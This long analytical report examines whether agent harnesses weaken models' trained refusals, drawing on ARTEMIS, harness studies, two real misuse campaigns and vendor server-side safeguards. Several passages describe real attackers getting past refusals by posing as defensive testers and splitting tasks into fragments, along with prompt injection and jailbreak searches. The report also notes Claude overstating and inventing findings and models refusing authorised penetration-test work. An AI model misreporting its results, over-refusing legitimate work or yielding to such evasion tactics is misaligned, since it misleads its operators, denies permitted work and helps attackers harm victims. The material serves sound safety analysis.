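The exercise was a penetration test, which organisations commission to find weaknesses before criminals do. It covered about 8,000 machines in 12 parts of the university's computer science networks. Each professional received $2,000 for about ten hours' work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. A researcher watched every agent and could stop it, and the university's IT staff monitored the network.

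Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity, from 1 point for a minor disclosure to 8 for a critical weakness. This scoring rewards difficult break-ins more than a normal penetration test would.

In ARTEMIS, a supervising model plans the work and hands parts of it to sub-agents, which run in a fork of Codex. A separate component writes new instructions for each sub-agent, and another checks whether a reported weakness is real. When a session ends, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears the context and continues. Codex itself stopped after less than 20 minutes, and CyAgent, a simpler research harness, stopped after just under two hours.

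| Harness | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, second version | Several supervising models in turn; Claude Sonnet 4 for sub-agents | 9 valid findings out of 11; ranked 2nd |
| ARTEMIS, first version | GPT-5 | 6 of 11; 7th |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7; 11th |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7; 14th |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5; 15th |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | Refused |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | Refused |
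| Incalmo | GPT-5 | Stalled while surveying the network |

The ranks cover the ten professionals and the five agents that submitted anything. Lin and colleagues blame Incalmo's rigid plan of tasks for its failure, which was not a refusal.

The paper's abstract compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, hardly less than the professional. The test is also weak evidence of whether ARTEMIS can get past defenders, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

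ARTEMIS's advantage seems to be on long jobs. On Cybench, a set of short hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the exercises in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Similarly, in the coding benchmarks, a simple loop did about as well as an elaborate harness on short tasks.

### Did the harness cause the change?

Lin and colleagues conclude that the design of the harness and its prompts was directly responsible for getting past the models' refusals. But their results show that a purpose-built harness wasn't necessary. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in Claude Code but did the work in CyAgent, though the researchers gave it the same instructions in each. GPT-5 refused in MAPTA but did the work in Codex and CyAgent. Models refused in only two of the seven combinations of model and harness that didn't stall.

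The comparison of Claude Code with CyAgent is the best controlled one available, since both used the same model and the same instructions from the researchers. The difference probably came from the rest of the text the model received, or else from chance. Lin and colleagues suspect that Claude Code's specialisation in software engineering makes Claude more likely to refuse a hacking task. That may be right, but GPT-5 didn't refuse in Codex, which is also a coding harness.

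MAPTA is a less clear case because it accepts only a list of targets. GPT-5 therefore didn't receive the researchers' full instructions, which also set limits on the test, and a bare list may look more like an attack.

ARTEMIS differed from the other harnesses in several ways. It wrote its own instructions for each sub-agent, divided the work and, in the second version, used supervising models from three companies. Lin and colleagues didn't remove these features one at a time, so their result can't show which mattered. They also ran ARTEMIS only twice.

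One run is especially weak evidence about refusal. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested sixteen combinations of model and harness on biosecurity tasks, found that refusals were inconsistent between runs. It also counts a model's own refusals separately from requests that the vendor blocked. This matters here because only the model's own refusals are a safeguard in the weights.

A better test would change only the harness. Lasso, a security company, ran one in August 2026, comparing Anthropic's agent kit with an open-source alternative. Underhill's *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (2026) reports that Lasso kept the model, prompt, tools and targets the same. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) reports that the two harnesses' results looked almost identical when averaged over 1,000 runs. But Lasso measured how well the agents attacked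 other systems, not whether they refused.

### How researchers measure refusal in agents

Early safety tests mostly put a harmful question to a chatbot and checked whether it answered. AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues released in 2024, gives agents openly malicious tasks that take several steps. It found that leading models of the time were surprisingly willing to comply, even without a jailbreak.

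Those results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out none of the harmful AgentHarm tasks in a small sample, with or without an added safety harness. Without that harness, it also refused 78% of the benchmark's harmless tasks, which have the same format, so the result doesn't show that it can recognise harm.

An agent may also refuse because it lacks a tool it needs. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore sorts refusals of AgentHarm prompts by whether the model cites the harm or the missing tools. Only refusals that cite the harm could be expected to survive a move to a harness that has those tools.

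### Five chemistry harnesses and four GPT models

The most direct controlled evidence comes from Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first on their own and then inside five harnesses that other researchers had built for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

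The table gives the change in that success rate, in percentage points, when the request was put plainly, with no attempt to disguise it.

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 1 of 50 requests on its own and to 36 of the same 50 in the DrugAgent harness, without any retraining. The STELLA harness made no difference to GPT-5.2's refusals, so a harness doesn't always weaken a model's refusals.

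The effect shrinks with each newer model. Averaged over the five harnesses, the change is about 22 points for GPT-5.2, 13 for GPT-5.5, 4 for GPT-5.6 Luna and slightly below zero for GPT-6 Luna. This pattern is encouraging. OpenAI may have become better at training refusals that hold in unfamiliar harnesses, but four models from one vendor are not enough to establish that.

The results were less encouraging when Lee and colleagues used an automated attacker that adapted to the model's earlier replies. The attacker succeeded on 2% of requests with GPT-6 Luna alone, and on 8% to 30% when the model ran in one of the harnesses. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. The researchers ran this test only once because of its cost.

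Each request counts for two points, so the small differences in the table mean very little. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and no chemists checked them. The measure also mixes willingness with ability, since an answer has to be substantive to count as harmful, and a scientific harness may help a model write one. Lee and colleagues don't know whether the instructions, the tools, the repeated model calls or something else caused the increases.

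### Larger studies of related behaviour

A much larger study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found that the harness had a small average effect, though it tested milder kinds of safety: social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the refusal of harmless requests. Gringras ran 60,112 evaluations of six models, both directly and in three harness designs. The harness design explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Two of the designs, including a simple loop, stayed within two points of the direct results on average.

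This result isn't comparable to Lee and colleagues' 70 points, because Gringras didn't test whether models refuse harmful tasks. The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. In the third design, which divides a question among several copies of the model, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found similarly mixed results when it tested four models on banking conduct rules in five harnesses. Average compliance varied only from 87.3% to 92.1%. But one Qwen model complied in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked its work and in 82.1% when it had to search for the rules itself, while a DeepSeek model hardly changed. The differences in how the harness affected each model fell just short of statistical significance.

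Results for agents that operate a computer through its screen are closer to the ARTEMIS case. According to *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), Claude models on their own declined a substantial share of tasks in which an ordinary-looking instruction led to harm. Agents built from a model and a separate framework attempted around 95% or more of them, regardless of how well the vendor had trained the model to be safe. The study counts a task as attempted if the agent went ahead in any one of three runs, which raises these figures.

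### EvoSafeHarness: protection that belongs to the harness

Some researchers use the harness to make up for weak refusals. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, have software write a safety harness for a particular model and kind of work. It goes roughly like this:

1. One model drafts a written policy for the agent and code that checks its tool calls.
2. A second review, which never sees the test tasks, rejects rules that depend on superficial details such as a file's name, because an attacker could simply rename the file.
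3. The draft faces increasingly large tests. These include ordinary tasks, so it can't score well by refusing everything.
4. The first model studies the failures and tries again.

Li and colleagues tested the results on DecodingTrust-Agent, a benchmark in which agents manage files, handle investments or serve a telecom company's customers. It contains direct and indirect attacks. In a direct attack, the user asks for something harmful, such as deleting a company's live data. An indirect attack is a prompt injection hidden in a file, message or tool description that the agent reads during a legitimate task. An attack succeeds if the agent achieves the harmful goal.

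Across five models, 479 of 1,050 attacks (45.6%) succeeded without the added harness and 105 (10.0%) succeeded with it. The agents completed 83.1% of ordinary tasks without the harness and only slightly fewer, 79.8%, with it. Progent, an older defence, stopped about as many attacks, but agents completed just 56.4% of ordinary tasks with it.

The average covers models with very different training. These are the success rates of the attacks on each one:

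| Model | Direct, without → with | Indirect, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9% → 1.0% | 7.6% → 1.0% |
| GLM-5 | 45.7% → 10.5% | 33.3% → 5.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4% → 14.3% | 39.0% → 6.7% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 54.3% → 4.8% | 61.0% → 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 81.0% → 32.4% | 61.0% → 11.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly all the direct attacks without the added harness, so an operator who removed it would gain almost nothing. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, removing the harness would raise the success rate of harmful requests from about a third to about four-fifths. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the harness, which is realistic for a customer talking to a bank's agent but not for someone who runs the agent.

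Two other studies support the view that this protection stays with the harness. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) put an open-weight Qwen model in a safety harness that software had developed around GPT-4o-mini. Attack success fell from 32.1% to 0.9% without further adjustment. Removing the harness would presumably remove the protection. *SafeEvolve* (2026) trained a model together with its harness and found that the model kept part of the safe behaviour after the harness was removed. The harness still gave more precise guidance while it was running, especially for refusing malicious requests.

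### What a model can tell about its operator

The attacks that EvoSafeHarness failed to stop show when a request is hard to judge. One group used hidden material to get the agent to send a client a scam, and these attacks succeeded in 9 of 15 cases with or without the added harness. Emailing the named client was a normal part of the job, and only the content was harmful. Li and colleagues' software didn't find a check that could separate such messages from honest ones.

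A harness can often catch an indirect attack by comparing the agent's action with the user's request. For example, the two conflict if the user asked to buy shares and the agent is about to sell them. This comparison doesn't catch a direct attack, because the harmful action is what the user requested. The harness has to determine whether the user should be allowed to make the request, which may depend on facts that aren't in the conversation.

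Penetration testing is an extreme case because a hired tester and a criminal hacker both scan the network, look for weak passwords and try to get in. Only the tester has the owner's permission, and the model can't check with the owner. It has only the information that the operator's harness provides. In the ARTEMIS test, the owner had given permission, so the two refusals were mistakes, though the same caution would have been desirable with a criminal operator.

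Training a model to refuse more doesn't solve this, because the model then turns away honest users too. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) tests tasks that conceal their purpose to varying degrees. In the more realistic setting, GPT-5 refused 78% of harmful tasks and 8% of harmless ones. In an idealised setting, it refused more of the harmful tasks (91%), but also more of the harmless ones (18%).

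Dividing a task limits what the model sees even more. A sub-agent asked to examine one server may not be told what the supervisor will use the answer for, even if no one intends to deceive it. In Gringras's third design, the harness split multiple-choice questions into parts and usually dropped the answer options, so the copies of the model doing the work answered a different question.

A harness can restore some of the lost view by keeping a record of the agent's actions. One of Li and colleagues' harnesses for financial work lets the agent either sell an asset or pay an outside account, but blocks it from doing the second after the first, in either order, because the two together could drain a client's money. A hostile operator would have no reason to keep such a record.

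Trained refusals therefore persist when the harness changes, but they are weaker. They hold best when the request is openly harmful and the model is recent and well trained, as with GPT-6 Luna in the plain chemistry requests or Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the direct attacks. They are much less reliable against a persistent attacker, or when the task has an innocent explanation that the model can't check. The operator of a custom harness writes that explanation and decides how much of the job each request reveals. The vendor can at least compare requests from the same account and ask the customer for proof of identity, which a model can't do within a single request.

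## Attackers who ran hosted models from their own tooling: two cases

Two campaigns against real targets give some evidence of how well refusals and vendor monitoring work against criminals and spies. In 2025 a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude in an espionage campaign to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in its own traffic and closed the accounts. In early 2026 a much less skilled attacker used commercial models in a campaign against hundreds of firewalls. Amazon discovered that campaign from outside, through a server the attacker had left open to the public.

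### GTG-1002 and its framework

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operation targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

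The group built a framework that used Claude Code as a component, so one harness ran inside another. The framework divided each campaign into small technical jobs, gave them to separate instances of Claude, tracked the results and moved the campaign from one phase to the next. It also connected Claude to security tools, mostly open-source programs that legitimate testers also use.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built this framework and that building it was the hardest part of the operation. Anthropic gives no figure for how long it took, but the work included setting up servers and connecting many tools, so it almost certainly took far longer than the afternoon a programmer might need for a minimal loop.

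Once the framework existed, a person entered a target and Claude did most of the rest. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the pace and volume of requests. People still made the main decisions:

| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
| Surveying networks | Worked almost alone, on several targets at once | Gave general direction |
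| Breaking in | 1 to 4 hours in Anthropic's example | 2 to 10 minutes to review the findings and approve the attempt |
| Using stolen logins | Tested them and worked out what each could reach | Reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | 2 to 6 hours in Anthropic's example | 5 to 20 minutes to review the results and approve what to take |
| Keeping records | All of it | None |

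In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Klein thinks the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

These decision points are approval logic, much like the prompts in Codex CLI or Claude Code. The attackers needed them to check Claude's reports before acting on them, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them.

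### Which safeguards acted against GTG-1002

The checks in the harness did not protect the victims, because the attackers would have been the ones answering any request for permission. Anthropic doesn't say which of Claude Code's permission modes the group used, or whether it altered the program. But at its peak the campaign made several requests a second, far too many for a person to read and approve one at a time.

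Claude's trained refusals did apply, because GTG-1002 depended on Anthropic's hosted model. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, describes asking Claude Code for a hacking program and getting a blunt refusal. GTG-1002 got past the same training by claiming to do defensive testing for legitimate security firms, and its framework gave each instance of Claude only a fragment of the job. As in the ARTEMIS test, the model could not check whether the network's owner had agreed.

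Refusals act before any harm is done, but Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused, so it is unclear whether the training delayed the group by minutes or weeks. Claude's errors are a better-documented obstacle. Claude reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to spend time checking its claims. Nobody designed this obstacle as a safeguard, and it will probably weaken as models become more reliable.

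Monitoring on Anthropic's servers was the safeguard that ended the campaign's use of Claude. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The company's detection systems include classifiers and YARA rules (patterns that security analysts write to recognise malicious material). One of these systems raised an alert, and people began to investigate immediately. Graham does not mention an automatic block, though some newer classifiers can stop a request while the model is still answering.

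Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so the last bans may have come up to 24 days after the first confirmed attack. Anthropic's examples show that Claude could break into a system or empty a database in a few hours. The response was therefore much too slow to prevent the first thefts, though it may have protected other targets.

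The investigation took time partly because the group had spread its work over many accounts and hidden where its traffic came from. Each account showed only part of the pattern. Closing the first suspicious one would have done little, so Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together.

A ban also doesn't remove access that an intruder already has. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had handed lasting access to other teams after the initial intrusions. Notifying those victims probably mattered more than the bans, because they could then look for the intruders and remove them. A ban doesn't deter a determined group for long, either. Graham told the committee that sophisticated attackers were already preparing for the next model.

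### Whether Anthropic should have noticed sooner

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. He suggested that a request to find weaknesses in a system should raise a flag at once. Graham answered that the group had hidden its traffic, split the attack into parts that looked harmless and deceived the model. CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack* reports that, according to Anthropic officials, the company identified malicious activity mostly by monitoring users' behaviour from outside, rather than through internal guardrails.

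Magaziner's proposal is reasonable if a flag only prompts a closer look, because blocking flagged requests would also stop honest testers. Even then, it would produce far more alerts than people could investigate, so the vendor would need to rank them, for example by how many unrelated organisations one customer appears to be testing. An attacker who uses many accounts weakens that kind of signal too.

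Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. When it published the report, it was also building early-warning systems for autonomous attacks and sharing what it had learned with other AI companies. Sharing this could help if a banned group moves to another vendor, where Anthropic's ban has no effect.

### Doubts about Anthropic's report

Security researchers complained that they couldn't check the account. Reports of this kind usually include indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, which let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder. Anthropic published none. Murray points out that defenders therefore couldn't tell whether they had been victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, found nothing in Anthropic's report that a defender could act on. The Stack, a technology news site, contrasts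 the report with one from October 2025 by the security firm Volexity on another suspected Chinese group, which included indicators.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. This helps those partners, but no one else can check the indicators. Graham repeated the main claims under oath, which makes them somewhat more credible, though he is also from Anthropic.

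How much the AI contributed is also in doubt. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks Claude had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done. Anthropic's wording hasn't always made this clearer. Its announcement originally gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. The announcement also described an attack "without substantial human intervention", while Klein told CyberScoop that it was neither fully automatic nor fully agentic.

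Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models. Anthropic does have commercial and political interests in how people see the episode, but Meta, a competitor, had its own interests, and LeCun's accusation isn't evidence about what happened.

Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose vendor was likely to catch it, and suggested that the group wanted publicity. Graham's simpler explanation is that American models were the best available. If he is right, some capable adversaries will accept a vendor's monitoring to get a better model, and safeguards on the vendor's servers can at least reach them.

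The 80 to 90% figure and the claim of a historic first call for caution because they support Anthropic's message about how powerful these models have become. The facts that matter most for safeguards are that the attackers misled Anthropic's model and worked for up to two weeks before anyone noticed. Anthropic had little reason to invent these facts, since they are embarrassing to the company.

### The FortiGate campaign

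AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's threat intelligence team, describes an attacker who compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The number of organisations is probably lower, because some owned several devices. At multiple organisations, the attacker also copied complete databases of login details and targeted the backup systems. Criminals often do this before demanding a ransom, but Amazon doesn't report any ransom demand.

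Amazon published its report on 20 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026). The last recorded activity was on 18 February, only two days earlier, so that date may be when Amazon stopped collecting evidence rather than when the attacker stopped.

Amazon thinks the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money, with low-to-medium technical skill. The campaign relied on weak passwords and logins without multi-factor authentication, and Amazon saw no use of flaws in the firewalls. The attacker could run standard tools but couldn't adapt when a plan failed. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against better-protected systems, after which the attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

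Amazon learned all this because the attacker had left unencrypted plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server. The files included programs for surveying networks, sorting stolen data and displaying results. Amazon concludes that AI wrote much of this code, partly because the comments merely restated function names and more effort had gone into formatting than robustness. A careless human programmer could write similar code, so style alone is weak evidence. The volume and variety of the code are harder to explain without AI if the group was as small and unskilled as Amazon thinks.

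The attacker used at least two commercial model providers, which Amazon doesn't name. The attacker used one model for most of the planning and programming, and another for extra help inside particular networks.

None of this establishes that the attacker had a full harness. Amazon describes software and plans that models wrote, but not an agent loop, and the attacker may have asked for code and run it by hand. The distinction matters for safeguards because a finished script needs no model, so a later refusal or ban has no effect on it. In GTG-1002, by contrast, Claude was doing the work, and a ban interrupted it.

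### Which safeguards acted against the FortiGate attacker

Approval prompts played no reported part. If the attacker did use a vendor's coding agent to write the scripts, its approval prompts wouldn't have controlled how the attacker used the scripts afterwards.

Amazon reports no refusals either, though models may have refused requests that left no trace in the files. In one case the attacker gave a model a complete map of a victim's internal network, including working logins, and asked for a plan to reach more systems. This request revealed more than the isolated fragments that GTG-1002 gave Claude. A hired tester might ask for something similar, but a cautious model or a classifier would have had plenty of information to judge it by. Amazon doesn't say how the model responded.

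It also doesn't mention any action by the model vendors, such as an alert or a ban, though Amazon shared its findings with partners that may have included them. The attacker used two providers, so neither could see all the requests. GTG-1002's many accounts similarly divided its activity, but this attacker seems to have wanted a second source of advice more than a way to hide. If the vendors did ban the attacker, the bans didn't prevent a campaign of more than five weeks. Amazon also intervened only after the attacker had compromised hundreds of devices.

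Only the targets' own defences worked in time. Up-to-date software and closed network ports blocked many of the attacker's attempts, and the final notes on one victim describe its main systems as well protected. These measures don't depend on which model or harness an attacker uses, or on whether a vendor is watching.

Amazon's report is easier to check than Anthropic's because it includes two internet addresses that the attacker used. Amazon warns that indicators have limited value here, because legitimate testers use most of the same tools. It also judges that such a campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team, which is plausible, but it had no comparison to test this against. Daniel Card, a security professional quoted by The Stack on the Anthropic case, observed that attackers already break into badly protected organisations with simple scripts. The attacker in Amazon's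 case might therefore have breached some of the 600 firewalls without any AI.

### What vendors' reports leave out

A vendor can report only the misuse it detects. Anthropic says it sees only how Claude is used, though it expects attackers to use other leading models in similar ways. GTG-1002 was also unusually conspicuous. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, so a group that worked more slowly, or used Claude for only a few steps, might have escaped notice.

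The two-week delay comes from a campaign that Anthropic caught. It can't serve as a typical detection time, because campaigns the company never noticed have no detection time. Nobody can calculate the share of attackers Anthropic catches without knowing how many it misses.

Amazon's discovery has a different bias, since it depended on an attacker who didn't protect their files. A more careful attacker using the same models would have left much less evidence. The two reports cover a noisy group and a careless one, so we can learn very little from them about attackers who are neither.

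Published cases can also make misuse look worse than it usually is, because companies have more reason to publish striking cases than dull ones. A larger set of cases reduces that problem but still omits undetected ones. A catalogue entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 designations like GTG-1002. The larger number could reflect more misuse, better detection or a decision to report more cases.

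Cases that outsiders discover could be a better test. For example, the two model providers in the FortiGate campaign could check whether they had flagged the attacker's accounts before Amazon found the server. If many providers did this for many independently discovered attacks, they could begin to estimate how much they miss. The estimate would still leave out attackers who left no evidence for anyone to find.

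## Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra: safeguards on the vendor's servers

Anthropic could end GTG-1002's use of Claude because every request from the group's framework had to pass through Anthropic's servers. Any harness that uses a hosted model must also send its requests through the vendor's servers, so the vendor can inspect each request, monitor the output as the model writes it, and withhold the answer. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that they were willing to sell to the public only with such checks.

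### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for both models, published on 9 June 2026. Anyone can buy Fable 5, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with organisations that defend critical software and belong to the Project Glasswing programme.

The difference is in the classifiers. Those added to Fable 5 look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using one model's answers to train another) and the development of frontier AI models. When a classifier detects one of these topics, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead, which is called fallback.

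In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers kept handing the work over to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, so the whole difference between them comes from the classifiers on Anthropic's servers, and an operator can't recover the lost performance by writing a better harness.

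Fallback disrupts honest users less than refusal does, because they still get an answer when a request triggers a classifier by mistake. Natural 20, a newsletter about AI, reports Anthropic's estimate that fallback happens in less than 5% of sessions. But most customers never ask about viruses or software flaws, so the rate must be much higher for biologists and security researchers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions triggers fallback to Opus 4.8.

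Fallback also hinders an adversary less. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but it is much newer than any model GTG-1002 had in 2025, and it may be enough for a group that wants to break into poorly protected companies. Fallback makes most sense as a way to withhold capabilities that only the newest model has. In biology, for example, Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to cause harm.

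The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, again describes one model with two levels of safeguards.

### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra under one name and changes the rules according to who is asking. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), also published on 1 September, the company rated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the level if it meets either of two conditions:

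- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

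Most customers can't use these abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the version released in September as limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security problems, with exploit creation blocked. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work and planned to widen that access through Daybreak, its programme for verified security professionals.

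GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models in the family, are rated High, the level below Critical. They have the safeguards OpenAI built for GPT-5.6.

### What happens to one request

Suppose a programmer uses a home-made harness to send Astra the source code of a popular program and asks the model to find a flaw and write an exploit.

OpenAI first uses what it knows about the account behind the API key to decide how strict to be. It trained Astra with an adjustable boundary for refusals, and for accounts it considers higher-risk, it selects a setting that makes Astra refuse most dual-use requests (those that could serve either defence or attack). Verified defenders get more help than ordinary customers. The refusal behaviour is trained into the weights, but the setting is on the server, where the harness can't change it.

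Astra then processes the request and may refuse some or all of it. If the request came from an ordinary account, Astra would probably review the code but decline to write the exploit.

If the model starts to answer, OpenAI has two ways to stop it. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers monitor the model's internal activity for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. When they detect one, the server stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then resumes if the content is harmless. An outside harness has no access to this internal activity, so its author can't see the classifiers or switch them off.

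The other check covers all conversations. A fast classifier identifies whether the subject is related to cybersecurity or to biology and chemistry. If it is, a slower model that can reason about the content assigns the response to a risk category and blocks it if the risk is too high. Running the slower model on every conversation would presumably cost too much.

Once the request is over, OpenAI can still act against the account. Repeated attempts to combine exploits, for example, may lead to an automated review and sometimes to a review by a person. OpenAI can then:

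- monitor the account more closely or block more of its requests
- suggest that the customer apply for verified access
- remove access to the most advanced cyber or biology capabilities
- suspend or ban the account.

This stage can catch a pattern that no single request reveals, but only if the vendor can review past requests. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days for safety monitoring. OpenAI has kept its promise to some customers not to store any of their data. That is better for privacy, but OpenAI probably has less data to examine if an investigation starts weeks after the first suspicious request.

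### Direct API access and cloud resellers

A custom harness normally reaches the model through the API, so safeguards that covered only the vendor's own apps would be nearly useless against the person who wrote the harness. OpenAI's check on cyber and biological content applies to every conversation, so it covers API use too.

Astra has another monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is going beyond what the user asked, for example by deleting data or transferring private files without permission. This monitor's coverage does depend on which OpenAI interface the programmer uses, the Responses API or the older Chat Completions API.

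| How the request arrives | What the monitor covers | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | The whole conversation | Pause or end the work; in some products the user can review it and resume |
| Responses API, with requests linked together | The whole conversation | End the work, with no way to resume |
| Responses API, with separate requests | Each request by itself | Send an alert |
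| Chat Completions API | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI leaves the Chat Completions API out of the monitor's coverage because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there, which also makes that API a poor choice for an agent. The gaps in coverage matter less for misuse than they seem to, because the monitor mainly protects the operator from the agent, and an operator who avoids it still faces the check on harmful content. But avoiding the monitor also removes some protection for strangers whose systems the agent damages by mistake. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

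Fable 5 is available through Anthropic's own API and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anyone using the model must accept the 30-day data retention rule, whichever program sends the request. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that prompts to Fable 5 pass through the classifiers, and that Anthropic warns these precautions are imperfect and may sometimes interfere unnecessarily. Natural 20 describes the automatic switch to Opus as a feature of some Claude interfaces, so a programmer may have to handle a blocked request differently.

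Intermediaries make it harder for a vendor to know who is using its model. A company that builds a product on the vendor's API may have thousands of users behind one key, and a cloud service, rather than the vendor, may hold the customer's account details. OpenAI lets API customers attach an identifier for each of their users so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. But the identifier is optional, and OpenAI depends on the customer to assign it honestly.

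### How hard the safeguards are to break

Testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without redesign, so vendors fear it most.

The newest results are for Astra. Before the release, OpenAI had four private firms search for jailbreaks and gave them more information about what had blocked each attempt than a customer would get. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which include how many forbidden subjects it opens up and how much of the model's ability survives. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. One part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100 AI chip. OpenAI thinks any model of this type probably has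 some universal jailbreaks.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

In OpenAI's most prominent result, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the server's classifiers, so the result measures the trained refusals. OpenAI designed the prompts to break earlier models, which makes those models' scores look worse than they would in ordinary use. Half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise the test.

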